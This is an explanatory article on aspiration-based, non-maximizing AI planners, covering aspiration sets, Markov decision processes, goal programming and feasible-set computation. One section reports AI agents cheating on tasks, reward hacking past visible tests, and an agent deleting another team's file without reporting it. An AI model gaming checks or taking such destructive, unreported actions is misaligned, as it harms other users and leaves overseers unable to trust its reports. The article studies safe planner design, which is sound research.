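# Multi-criteria aspiration sets and secondary safety criteria in non-maximizing planners

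## Planners that aim for an acceptable range instead of a maximum

An aspiration-based planner is a program that picks actions so that several measured quantities end up, on average, within limits its user has set. Most planning and learning software instead looks for the behaviour that maximizes a single score defined by its designer. Researchers in AI safety proposed the aspiration-based design because they expect a program to take drastic actions less often if it isn't maximizing a score.

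Limits usually leave many ways of doing a job, so the planner needs another way to choose among them. The proposals use secondary safety criteria, which rate an action on something other than the task, such as how much it disturbs the surroundings or how random the planner's choice is. But these criteria are scores too, so a planner that simply takes the action with the best safety rating may still be optimizing. Much of the debate about the design is about whether it is.

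### A cup of tea as a planning problem

*SatisfIA*, a project proposal for AI Safety Camp (a programme that recruits people to work on research projects), gives the example of an AI butler asked to make tea. The user wants 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, in at most ten minutes, with at most $1 worth of resources and at least a 95% probability of success. The maximizing version would be to make as much tea as possible, as fast and cheaply as possible, with the highest possible probability of success.

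To plan this, the program needs a model of the kitchen. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, use a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. A state might record how hot the water is, how full the cup is and how many minutes have passed. The actions might be filling the kettle, switching it on, pouring and waiting. With an old kettle, switching it on could lead to hot water with probability 0.98 and to a blown fuse with probability 0.02. Dima and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the planner can never return to a state it has left, which is guaranteed if each state records the time.

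Textbook MDPs also contain a reward function, the score to maximize. Dima and colleagues leave it out and put evaluation metrics in its place: measured quantities that matter for the task, which need not be things to increase. Each step changes each metric by some amount, and the sum of the changes over one run is the total. If a run h passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T by way of actions a₁, …, a_T, its total is

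τ(h) = f(s₀, a₁, s₁) + f(s₁, a₂, s₂) + … + f(s_{T−1}, a_T, s_T),

where f gives the change at each step. For temperature, the total is therefore the final temperature minus the starting one. With volume, temperature, time and cost as metrics, f and τ are vectors of four numbers. The success probability fits the same scheme through a fifth metric that rises by 1 if the run ends with acceptable tea and otherwise stays at 0. Its average over runs is the probability of success.

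A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Both the policy and the kitchen involve chance, so one policy can produce different totals on different runs. The expected total is the average of these totals, weighted by their probabilities. In Dima and colleagues' design, the user's limits apply to the expected total, so the total on a single run can fall outside them. For example, a butler that pours 50 ml half the time and 200 ml the other half has an expected volume of 125 ml, which is well inside the range, but it never serves an acceptable cup. Only the fifth metric would rule out this butler.

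### Why maximizing tends towards extremes

Suppose the designer scores the butler on volume and speed alone. The score leaves out the state of the counter, the hot water someone else needs for a shower, and the working life of the kettle. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this kind of omission in a world with limited resources, where the user cares about L attributes and the score includes only J of them. They prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the score includes, and get a higher score, so the optimization would not have settled.

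The proof depends on that exchange being possible, but in a real kitchen it is only partly possible, because leaving the counter dirtier speeds up the work a little and then no more. Maximizing an imperfect score can also work better than stopping short of the maximum. Members of the SatisfIA project simulated an agent that shops for a household with only a rough knowledge of its preferences. With moderate errors, the plans that the agent ranked highest were also the best on average by the household's true preferences. When the researchers tripled the spread of the errors, true quality rose with estimated rank up to about the top 5% of plans and then fell sharply. The danger of maximizing grows with the error in the score, and a designer who knew the size of that error could correct for much of it.

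Tests of current AI agents show how often they satisfy the wording of a task without serving its purpose. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the worst result was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and filed no report.

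These agents are language models, and none of them searches an explicit MDP for the highest score, so we cannot conclude from the figures that maximization causes the cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model in its cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did not do so at higher rates. AISI infers that the details of training matter a great deal.

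Giving a planner an acceptable range may not be enough to stop it from cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests is accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's submission. A pass mark is an acceptable range, so an agent that cheats its way past the mark has met the goal as stated, just as deleting the other team's file would meet the goal of freeing at least 9,000 MB. A planner with a range therefore needs either more metrics, so that the shortcut falls outside the limits, or some other reason to avoid the shortcut.

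### Maximizers, satisficers and aspirations

Jacobs (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction*, defines a maximizer as an agent whose algorithm takes an objective function and searches for the action with the highest predicted value. Without the search in the definition, every agent would count as a maximizer, because an observer can afterwards construct a function that any given behaviour maximizes, for instance by assigning 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else.

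A satisficer accepts any option whose score reaches a threshold. Dima and colleagues trace the idea to a 1956 article by Herbert Simon. A butler that satisfices on the volume of tea can stop looking when it finds a plan that yields 100 ml. But its score still treats more tea as better, and a plan that floods the kitchen also passes the threshold. Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* contrasts this with an aspiration, which sets a target for a metric without assuming that more of it is good. Heitzig's examples of such metrics include global mean temperature, a client's body mass and the position of the agent's right thumb. For the butler, adding an upper limit of 150 ml would rule out the plan that floods the kitchen.

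The two approaches overlap, so SatisfIA's project page overstates the difference when it calls them fundamentally different. The butler's limits on time and cost are one-sided, as is the GDP condition in the page's own example of a climate-managing system, which must keep warming between zero and two degrees without decreasing global GDP. Dima and colleagues also point out that when there is a single metric and the top of the acceptable range is the highest achievable value, their planner starts out as a form of satisficer.

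The page rejects satisficing because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But a range is also a target, so the same objection applies to it. A butler that can make the thermometer falsely read 100°C can just as easily make it read 75°C. A better argument for ranges concerns how many policies they leave open.

### How much freedom a range leaves

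Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 3. Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, makes this argument by counting dimensions. A policy is a table of probabilities. If n of its entries can vary freely, each policy is a point in n-dimensional space, and all the policies together fill a solid region of that space. The argument depends on how much of that region fulfils a given goal.

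When n = 2, the butler has two opportunities to pour 100 ml of tea. It pours with probability p at the first and q at the second, so the expected volume is 100p + 100q ml. The possible policies form a square with sides of length 1.

| Goal for the expected volume | Policies that fulfil it | Dimension | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | the corner p = q = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 120 ml | the line p + q = 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
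| 100 to 150 ml | the band where p + q lies between 1 and 1.5 | 2 | 37.5% |

Heitzig's general claim follows the same pattern. Usually only one policy, or a handful of nearly equivalent ones, maximizes a given function, and these form a set of measure zero, meaning it has no volume. However, if every policy gets the same score, all of them are maximal. An exact target value imposes one equation, which reduces the dimension from n to n − 1, so the set is large but still has no volume. An interval leaves a set of full dimension n with positive volume, though that volume can be tiny if the interval is narrow.

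Not all of the extra policies are good. In the example, p = 1 with q = 0.2 and p = q = 0.6 both give an expected volume of 120 ml. With p = 1 the butler always serves some tea, but with p = q = 0.6 it leaves the cup empty in 16% of runs and pours 200 ml in 36%. Heitzig gives a much worse case in the post on the formal framework. A planner can hit any achievable expected value by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities, between the policy that minimizes the metric and the policy that maximizes it. If its task were to return global mean temperature to the pre-industrial level, it might achieve exactly that expected temperature by choosing at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

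Volume also depends on the model as much as on the world. A modeller who lists fifty ways of knocking over the kettle and one way of filling it has created a large space of policies, most of them useless. The counting argument does show that aiming for a range lets other criteria influence the choice, whereas aiming for a maximum would normally settle it.

### The SatisfIA project and its premises

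Most of this work comes from SatisfIA, a volunteer project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Heitzig and a colleague began by modifying existing learning algorithms, but ran into difficulties that had more to do with learning than with aspirations. After discussions in 2023, including some at an online AI safety conference, Heitzig turned to planning with a known model of the environment. A series of posts from late April 2024 starts with an exact target for a single metric and moves on to intervals. Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* sketches the extension to several metrics. Dima and colleagues, including Heitzig, published the full algorithm for several metrics in August 2024 and a slightly corrected version in February 2025.

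Jacobs presents the project's working hypotheses as premises for readers to accept, not as findings. The central one is that a powerful AI system must not maximize any function of the state or history of the world. This hypothesis rests on doubt that anyone can supply a function that would be safe to maximize. People have never agreed on what is valuable, a formal version of their values might be too complex to compute with, and it might be impossible to verify that the system follows it. By design, a planner may still maximize functions of its own policy, such as how random the policy is. Jacobs also concedes that a planner could cause other agents to do the maximizing, but leaves that problem outside the project's scope.

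Another premise is that programmers must write the decision rule by hand, so that they know its properties in advance and can ideally prove them. The rule must not emerge from training. This excludes any system that consists of one large neural network, and so a designer could not simply add an aspiration set to a present-day language model and claim the guarantees. The system would need a separate model of the world, which could be learned, and a fixed procedure that plans with it. (Related proposals are less strict. Quantilizers, which draw at random from the better part of a trusted set of actions, still rank those actions by a score.)

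The project also assumes that there are useful safety criteria largely independent of human values. Jacobs mentions how random the planner's decisions are, how much it changes its environment, how novel its behaviour is and how capable it is of altering the world drastically, and loosely compares such criteria to caution, modesty and patience. The project depends heavily on this assumption because the acceptable set contains both careful and reckless policies, and the criteria have to separate them without any information about what people care about. This could go wrong in the kitchen, for example, where a criterion that only counts changes to the surroundings treats a broken cup and a washed cup alike until someone decides which changes should count for more.

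## Writing the goal as a set of acceptable values

The user of an aspiration-based planner decides which quantities it should measure and which combinations of their expected totals are good enough. These combinations form the aspiration set. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro per piece.

The errand needs three metrics: the number of oranges (o), the number of apples (a) and the cost in euros (c). Buying an orange for 90 cents raises o by 1 and c by 0.9. The aspiration set is

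{(o, a, c) : o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, o + a = 10, c ≤ o + a}.

The set includes ten apples for €10 and a mix of four oranges and six apples for €7, but not nine apples for €2, even though they cost less.

The price per piece would not work as a metric, because the planner needs quantities whose changes add up to a meaningful total. The condition c ≤ o + a limits the whole bill, so the planner may pay €1.40 for an orange if the rest of the fruit is cheap enough. A user who wants the limit to hold for every piece can add a metric that counts the pieces costing more than a euro, and accept only an expected total of 0. Since a count is never negative, an expected total of 0 means that the planner never buys such a piece. Dima and colleagues' general definition requires a bounded set, but this set has no lower limit on cost. Adding c ≥ 0 fixes this.

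An aspiration set can come from another part of the system instead of a person. Dima and colleagues mention hierarchical planners, in which the top level splits a large task into subtasks and passes each one down as an aspiration set. The top level may be a maximizer, in which case we can infer little about the whole system from the moderation of the lower levels.

### Convexity and trade-offs

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Any list of linear limits, such as c ≤ o + a, produces a convex set. The planner relies on convexity because it often randomizes between plans. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between two plans, the expected total is halfway between theirs. With a convex set, any mixture of acceptable plans is therefore acceptable too.

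Some wishes don't have this form. Suppose the user wants ten oranges or ten apples but dislikes mixed baskets. Then (10, 0) and (0, 10) are acceptable, but the midpoint (5, 5) is not. Tossing a coin to choose between ten oranges and ten apples also gives an expected total of (5, 5), yet the user would be happy with either result. No set of expected fruit counts can distinguish the coin toss from the mixed basket. The user can distinguish them by adding a metric that rises by 1 whenever a run ends with both kinds of fruit in the basket, and accepting only an expected total of 0 for that metric.

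The shape of the set also determines which trade-offs the planner may make. In the fruit set, an apple can always replace an orange. The limits on the butler's tea form a box, in which each metric has its own range, so quick service cannot make up for a small cup. A user who would wait longer for a bigger cup could replace the ten-minute limit with t ≤ v/15, where t is the time in minutes and v is the volume in millilitres. This allows ten minutes for 150 ml but only six minutes and forty seconds for 100 ml.

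Dima and colleagues stress that their planner never combines the metrics into a single value. A sloping limit like t ≤ v/15 contains a rate of exchange between minutes and millilitres, so the user still has to compare unlike things. But the planner uses this rate only to determine which combinations are acceptable, not to rank the acceptable ones. A weighted score has to rank every combination, which causes trouble in the fruit errand. Suppose that apples cost 80 cents each, and that the score adds w points for each apple and subtracts one point for each euro spent. No value of w makes a maximizer stop at ten apples, because it buys every apple in the shop if w is above 0.8 and none if w is below 0.8, and all quantities tie at exactly 0.8.

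Units matter less as well. Switching from euros to cents means rewriting the limits, but the same policies remain acceptable. According to Dima and colleagues, such rescaling does not affect most of their method, and neither does replacing the two fruit counts with their sum and difference. The exceptions are one preparatory search, which uses angles between vectors of totals, and certain safety criteria, such as variance.

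### Limits on the probability of an event

Limits on expected totals can also express limits on probabilities, as the butler's success metric does. The user can add an event metric of this kind for anything that the final state of a run records, wanted or unwanted. With d such metrics, of which the first k stand for wanted events and the rest for unwanted ones, Dima and colleagues write the aspiration set as

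[α, 1]^k × [0, β]^(d−k).

Each wanted event must have a probability of at least α, and each unwanted event a probability of at most β. For the butler, the wanted event could be an acceptable cup of tea, with α = 0.95, and the unwanted events could be a blown fuse and a scald, with β = 0.01. The events may overlap or depend on each other, as long as some policy can meet all the limits at once. An old kettle that blows the fuse 2% of the time would exceed β, so the butler would need another way to heat the water.

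Limits on expected values do little to constrain a single run, and event limits make up for this weakness. An upper limit on the expected value of a quantity that cannot be negative does give some protection. For example, if the expected bill is at most €10, the probability of spending €100 or more is at most 10%, but few shoppers would find that reassuring. With an event metric, the user can instead demand that the bill exceed €12 in at most 1% of runs. Similarly, a strict limit on the probability of ending far from the target temperature would rule out the climate planner that gambles between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

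The idea is old in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and management. INFORMS, the field's professional society, credits Abraham Charnes and William Cooper with chance-constrained programming, in which a plan must meet its constraints with a probability fixed in advance.

If the butler meets each of four requirements in 95% of runs, it may meet all four together in only 80%, because the failures can fall on different runs. *SatisfIA* avoids this by setting a 95% probability of success for the whole task. An event metric also doesn't measure the size of a miss, so a cup of 151 ml and a flood each count as one failure. To limit the damage in the remaining 5% of runs, the user has to keep a limit on the expected volume or define the flood as a separate unwanted event.

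### Exact targets, thresholds and ranges

For each metric, the user can set an exact target, an upper or lower limit, or a range. An exact target suits a quantity for which errors in both directions are equally bad, but it can make the planner do odd things for the sake of precision. Suppose the fruit stall has only nine pieces left on one trip in ten. To bring the expected number to exactly ten, the planner has to buy more than ten on some other trips, for instance eleven on one in nine of them, which benefits nobody. If the user accepts anything from 9.5 to 10.5, the planner can buy ten when they are available and nine otherwise, which gives an expected number of 9.9.

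One-sided limits are natural for costs and for the probability of success, and they spare the user from inventing a second limit that can do harm. For example, a butler told to make good tea with a probability between 95% and 97% would have to spoil some cups on purpose if the task turned out to be easy. But *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a summary of the SatisfIA posts, points out that a lower limit alone leaves the highest achievable value inside the set, so the planner can still maximize.

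A two-sided range is easiest to justify when an extreme value would itself be a sign that something has gone wrong. The upper limit on the volume of tea, for example, rules out the flooded kitchen and other strange plans that the user never imagined. A very narrow range brings back the problems of an exact target, while a very wide one excludes few plans, so avoiding bad ones depends mostly on the safety criteria.

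### Goal programming and the reference-point method

Operations researchers were writing goals as targets and ranges long before anyone worked on AI safety. INFORMS dates goal programming to 1955 and links it to Simon's satisficing. In that year Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson (1955), in *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming*, adapted a standard optimization technique to the estimation of executives' pay. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations (Part I)*, describe the general method. The user sets a goal for each quantity, and the program looks for the plan that minimizes

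w₁⁺δ₁⁺ + w₁⁻δ₁⁻ + w₂⁺δ₂⁺ + w₂⁻δ₂⁻ + …,

where δᵢ⁺ is the amount by which the plan exceeds goal i, δᵢ⁻ is the amount by which it falls short, and the w's are penalties chosen by the user. In goal interval programming the penalty is at its lowest across a whole range and rises on either side. If a plan can reach every range, all such plans tie, just as all points of an aspiration set are equally acceptable. The weights matter only when the plan has to miss something. Charnes and Cooper also allow "preemptive" weights, which put goals into strict classes, so that no gain on a lower goal can make up for any loss on a higher one.

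Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, objects that goal programming stops too early. If the goals turn out to be easy, the program settles for exactly what the user asked for, even when it could improve every quantity at no cost. Wierzbicki compares the ideal program to a perfect staff whose boss sets targets. Once the targets are within reach, the staff does not start "gossiping over drinks" but looks for something better. In the reference-point method, developed from 1980 at an international research institute near Vienna, the user sets an aspiration level q̄ᵢ for each quantity qᵢ and the program maximizes an achievement function. When more of every quantity is better and the units are comparable, a simple version is

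σ = minᵢ (qᵢ − q̄ᵢ) + ε Σᵢ (qᵢ − q̄ᵢ),

with a small positive number ε. The first term is the result for the quantity that does worst against its aspiration level. The second mostly breaks ties, so that the program does not pass up a free improvement in the other quantities.

Suppose the user wants six oranges and four apples, and the budget allows 8, 10 or 14 pieces. Goal programming penalizes every missing or surplus piece equally. The aspiration set accepts five to seven oranges and three to five apples. The planner in the last column buys as many oranges as possible while still getting at least four apples. The table lists the whole-fruit baskets each method could choose, with oranges first.

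| Pieces the budget allows | Goal programming | Reference-point method | Aspiration set | Most oranges, at least 4 apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6+2, 5+3 or 4+4 | 5+3 | 5+3 | 4+4 |
| 10 | 6+4 | 6+4 | six different baskets | 6+4 |
| 14 | 6+4 | 8+6 | nine different baskets | 10+4 |

*On goal programming formulations of the reference point method* (Ogryczak, 2001) shows how close the two methods are by writing both in terms of the surplus δ⁺ and the shortfall δ⁻. In classical goal programming, no outcome can be better than the goal itself. The reference-point version gives δ⁺ a negative penalty, so outcomes that exceed the goal score better than the goal. With this small change, the method keeps optimizing past the goal instead of stopping there.

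Wierzbicki's objection is sound if the listed quantities should all be increased and the list is complete, because it is then a waste to forgo an improvement that makes nothing else on the list worse. But a planner that uses every surplus to push the listed quantities further may harm something nobody listed, and the designers of aspiration-based planners want to use that surplus for safety criteria instead. Wierzbicki's method can also handle quantities that the user wants to keep near a level, but the achievement function for such a quantity usually rises from 0 at the lowest tolerable value to 1 at the aspiration level, then falls back to 0 at the highest tolerable value, so one point in the range still scores higher than all the others.

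The last column of the table is a simple case of a constrained MDP, which is an MDP with one quantity to maximize and limits on the expected totals of others. A butler of this type might serve as much tea as it can within ten minutes and $1. It would normally use up at least one of these allowances, because using spare time or money to make more tea would raise its score. If the user sets an allowance too generously, the butler will use the surplus. An aspiration-based planner can use the surplus too, but its goal gives it no reason to. However, if the constrained MDP maximizes a safety rating instead of the volume of tea, it becomes a planner that always takes the top-rated policy in the aspiration set. The difference between the two approaches therefore depends on how the aspiration-based planner uses its safety criteria.

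### Setting the thresholds

Economists have recently made a separate case for goals with several limits. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want AI developers to replace optimization with satisficing, meaning that a system meets several "non-substitutable thresholds" at once without pushing any one objective to the extreme. Their model is the Doughnut, a framework by the economist Kate Raworth that sets minimum levels for social needs such as health and education, and maximum levels for environmental pressures such as climate change and water use.

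Non-substitutable thresholds make the aspiration set a box with no sloping sides. O'Neill and colleagues give a hypothetical scenario in which AI improves health, education and access to energy but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. A weighted index could record this as progress. With separate thresholds, gains in health cannot offset a shortfall in employment. They add that a system tasked with "getting us into the Doughnut" is harder to imagine going disastrously wrong than one tasked with maximizing GDP, but this is an appeal to intuition that they do not test. A box can be too rigid, since few people would reject a large gain in health because of a tiny shortfall in connectivity.

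The levels are hard to choose. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity already exceeds seven of nine planetary boundaries while billions of people cannot meet their essential needs, so the world would start far outside the set. Unreachable targets also cause trouble for programs that learn by trial and error. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a satisficing learner whose satisfaction level is too high keeps exploring and never settles on an option. The paper examines adjusting the level from observations as a remedy. This makes the goal easier to reach, but it would be dangerous for a safety limit, because the program would relax a limit that the user may have meant to be firm.

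Wierzbicki leaves the adjustment to the user. The software estimates the best and worst plausible values of each quantity, and the user sets aspiration levels within that range and may change them after seeing the resulting plan. The levels still depend on judgement. Charnes and Cooper describe a US Coast Guard programme against oil spills whose goal was to monitor 20% to 40% of oil transfers between ships and shore. The penalties around that range depended partly on how much managers trusted an assumed link between monitoring and spills, and partly on their preferences.

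An aspiration set places no limit on a quantity the user leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that maximizing an incomplete score can drive the omitted attributes to their minimum. This result does not carry over directly, because an aspiration set gives the planner no reason to reduce those attributes, but it does not protect them either. The fruit set, for example, accepts ten rotten apples. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the same problem for language models, which can satisfy every safety constraint and still cause subtle harm over long use, and argues that listing possible harms becomes harder as AI systems gain autonomy and work in more complex settings. A fruit buyer can add a metric for rotten apples after one bad trip, but some omissions would cause too much harm to discover that way.

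## Finding which expected totals are achievable

An aspiration set describes what the user would accept, which may be more than any policy can deliver. So before acting, the planner works out the feasible set, which contains every expected total that some policy can produce. If the two sets don't overlap, the task is impossible.

### Two days of shopping

Suppose the planner has two days to buy apples. Each day it can rest, go to the market and buy four apples for €4, or go to the orchard and buy three apples for €1. The user wants an expected total of 5 to 6 apples for €2 to €4. There are nine possible plans, with six different totals.

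| Plan (in either order) | Apples | Euros |
|---|---|---|
| Rest twice | 0 | 0 |
| Orchard and rest | 3 | 1 |
| Market and rest | 4 | 4 |
| Orchard twice | 6 | 2 |
| Market and orchard | 7 | 5 |
| Market twice | 8 | 8 |

If we plot apples against euros, the totals (0, 0), (8, 8) and (6, 2) are the corners of a triangle, and the other three are the midpoints of its sides. The planner can reach any point in the triangle as an expected total by randomizing between plans, so the triangle is the feasible set. The user's limits form a rectangle that lies inside the triangle and touches its boundary only at (6, 2).

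Going to the orchard twice is the only one of the nine plans that meets the limits, so every other solution involves chance. For example, the planner can reach the expected total (5, 3) with a three-way draw at the start: the orchard twice with probability 50%, the market twice with 25%, and two days of rest with 25%. It can also follow an orchard-first policy, going to the orchard on the first day and tossing a coin between the market and resting on the second. The draw yields 0, 6 or 8 apples and the orchard-first policy yields 3 or 7, but both average five apples at an average cost of €3.

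### Why the feasible set has flat sides

The triangle is a simple case of a polytope, a convex shape with finitely many corners and flat sides. To see why feasible sets have this form, it helps to describe a policy by how often it does things. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected number of times that the planner takes action a in state s during a run. As Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out, expected totals can depend on products of a policy's action probabilities, which makes them awkward to work with directly. For example, if the planner drives to town with probability x and then enters a shop with probability y, it enters the shop with probability xy. The occupancy measure already contains this product, so expected totals depend on it in a simple, linear way:

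expected total = Σ μ(s, a) · (expected change in the metrics when taking a in s),

where the sum runs over all states and actions.

Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The planner leaves each state as often as it enters it, so for every state s′ in which it still has to act,

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a).

Here p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Grand-Clément derives these equations for endless runs in which later steps count for less. They also hold without discounting when every run ends, as in the shopping example. The equations are linear, and together with the condition that no frequency is negative, they define a polytope. Each point corresponds to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the total for state s. The corners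 correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

The feasible set is a polytope because a linear map turns one polytope into another. For the shopping trip, the occupancy measures form a four-dimensional polytope with nine corners, one for each plan. The map to apples and euros turns it into a triangle. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) states the general rule for long-run average costs that every corner of the new polytope comes from a corner of the original, but some original corners may map to points that aren't corners, such as the midpoints here.

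Giving the policy memory doesn't enlarge the feasible set. Dima and colleagues prove this by noting that every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected total, as some policy without memory. They then show that mixtures of deterministic policies cover the whole set. Each corner of the set maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics, and a deterministic policy can always achieve such a maximum. For example, going to the orchard twice maximizes the number of apples minus twice the cost.

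### Working backwards from the last day

The planner also needs to know what remains achievable later in the run. Dima and colleagues write V(s) for the feasible set of future totals from state s, and Q(s, a) for the set that remains if the planner takes action a there. At the end of a run nothing more can change, so V contains only the zero vector. For earlier states,

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + V(s′) ),

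V(s) = all mixtures Σₐ p(a) · Q(s, a),

where f(s, a, s′) is the change in the metrics and p is any set of action probabilities. Adding a vector to a set shifts the whole set. A weighted sum of sets contains every point that we can get by taking one point from each set and averaging them with those weights.

On the second day of the shopping trip, V is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 4) and (3, 1). Resting on the first day leaves this triangle where it is. Going to the market shifts it by (4, 4), and going to the orchard shifts it by (3, 1). The smallest convex set containing all three triangles is the large triangle found earlier.

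The shifted triangles show that after a market trip on the first day, reaching an expected total of five apples costs at least €4.33 in all, which is over the limit. After a day of rest, the planner can buy at most four apples. It may still choose either option with some probability, as in the three-way draw, if its other choices make up the difference.

### The cost of an exact calculation

Larger problems can have too many corners to list. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) proves this for planners with two goals, reaching a red state and reaching a blue one. The Pareto curve is the part of the boundary where neither goal's probability can rise without the other's falling. In the paper's examples with n states, this curve has at least n^(c·log n) corners for some constant c > 0, a number that grows faster than any fixed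 power of n.

The proof starts from known road networks in which each road has, say, a travel time and a toll, and the best compromises between total time and total toll form a curve with that many corners. In the MDP, each road the planner takes carries a small chance of ending up in the red state and another of ending up in the blue one. Etessami and colleagues set these chances so that a route's overall probability of reaching red equals a constant minus a multiple of its total time, and its probability of reaching blue equals a constant minus a multiple of its total toll. The Pareto curve of the MDP therefore has as many corners as the road network's curve.

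Testing a single goal is much easier. Etessami and colleagues test whether given probabilities are achievable by solving a linear program whose unknowns are expected numbers of visits. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP. Adding the user's limits as further constraints would test an aspiration set in the same way. The solution also supplies a policy, which is enough for a user who wants any acceptable policy. An aspiration-based planner needs more, because it chooses among acceptable actions at every step and must know which expected totals remain achievable after each one.

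Recent algorithms find the corners more efficiently. The algorithm in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) solves an ordinary single-score problem once to find one corner of the Pareto front (the Pareto curve for any number of metrics). It then evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from that corner's policy in a single state, and discards any that another of them beats on at least one metric and matches or beats on the rest. The convex hull of the remaining totals shows which faces of the front meet at the corner and where the next corners lie. The algorithm repeats this at each new corner, so it needs one round per corner.

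The method works because neighbouring corners almost always belong to policies that differ in only one state. The shopping trip is an exception because both days offer exactly the same terms. Resting twice and going to the orchard twice are neighbouring corners, yet these plans differ on both days. If an orchard trip cost €1.10 on the second day, going there only on the first day would become a corner between them. For average costs, Luo and Pappas show that the planner needs to randomize in only one state to reach a point on an edge between two neighbours.

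These algorithms still visit every corner of the front, so they are slow when it has very many corners. The front is also only part of the boundary. For a shopper who always prefers more apples and lower costs, the front leaves out the side from (0, 0) to (8, 8), where the planner only rests or goes to the market. An aspiration-based planner has no such fixed preference, and its target may lie near any side.

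### Endless runs and the number of plans to mix

When every run ends, there are finitely many deterministic policies and so finitely many corners. Endless runs can produce infinitely many. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, give an example with two metrics and two discount factors: with each step, further gains lose a quarter of their weight in one metric and half in the other. The planner can spend r steps collecting gains in the second metric before it moves on to collect the first. Its totals are then

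(1 + 3^r / 4^(r−1), 2 − 1 / 2^(r−1)),

which gives (5, 0), (4, 1), (3.25, 1.5) and so on, approaching (1, 2). Every one of these points is a corner. The earlier argument for a polytope fails because the two discount factors weight the same visits differently, so no single occupancy measure determines both totals.

Even so, Main and Randour prove that if every strategy has a finite expected total, the planner can match any achievable expected total of d metrics by drawing one of at most d + 1 deterministic strategies at the start and following it throughout. These strategies may need memory, for instance to count the r steps. If some expected totals are infinite, such a draw can still come as close as desired.

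One example of the value of mixing strategies is a commuter who can cycle to work or wait for a train that a strike may delay. No deterministic strategy gives the commuter both a more than 90% chance of arriving on time and an average journey below 27 time units. The commuter can achieve both by randomly choosing between always taking the train and trying the train twice before cycling.

### Reference policies and simplices

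Dima and colleagues avoid calculating the full feasible set by choosing d + 1 deterministic reference policies, whose expected totals at each state are the corners of a simplex (a triangle for two metrics, a tetrahedron for three). The simplex lies inside the feasible set because the planner can reach any point in it by mixing the reference policies. It may be much smaller than the feasible set, but the planner has to store only d + 1 totals for each state and each action. The planner is still guaranteed to fulfil the aspiration as long as the aspiration set overlaps the simplex at the start. Whenever the task is achievable, some choice of reference policies makes them overlap.

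To find such policies, the program picks an achievable point x in the aspiration set and looks for totals that surround it:

1. Choose a direction at random.
2. Work backwards from the end of the run. At each state, pick the action whose expected future total, as seen from x, lies closest to the chosen direction. Later states use only a fraction of x, in proportion to the steps that remain.
3. Check whether the totals found so far surround x. If they do, keep d + 1 that surround it and stop.
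4. Otherwise, average the directions that lead from the totals found so far to x, and return to step 2 with this new direction.

In the shopping example, let x be (5.5, 3), the centre of the user's rectangle, and let the first direction point towards higher cost. The search first finds the policy of choosing the market twice, with total (8, 8), then the orchard followed by rest, with total (3, 1), and then the orchard twice, with total (6, 2). These totals surround x, so the search stops after three rounds. The triangle they form covers most of the rectangle but leaves out a sliver around (5, 4), a total that the planner could have achieved with other reference policies.

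Dima and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the average number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of metrics, d. If the totals fell evenly in random directions around x, the search would need exactly 2d + 1 rounds on average. The actual search uses deliberately chosen directions, so it should need fewer. To check this, they generated random trees with ten time steps, two actions per state and two possible outcomes per action, which gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, final states. They ran 1,000 simulations for each value of d from one to eight. The average was always below 2d + 1, so eight metrics took fewer than 17 rounds on average.

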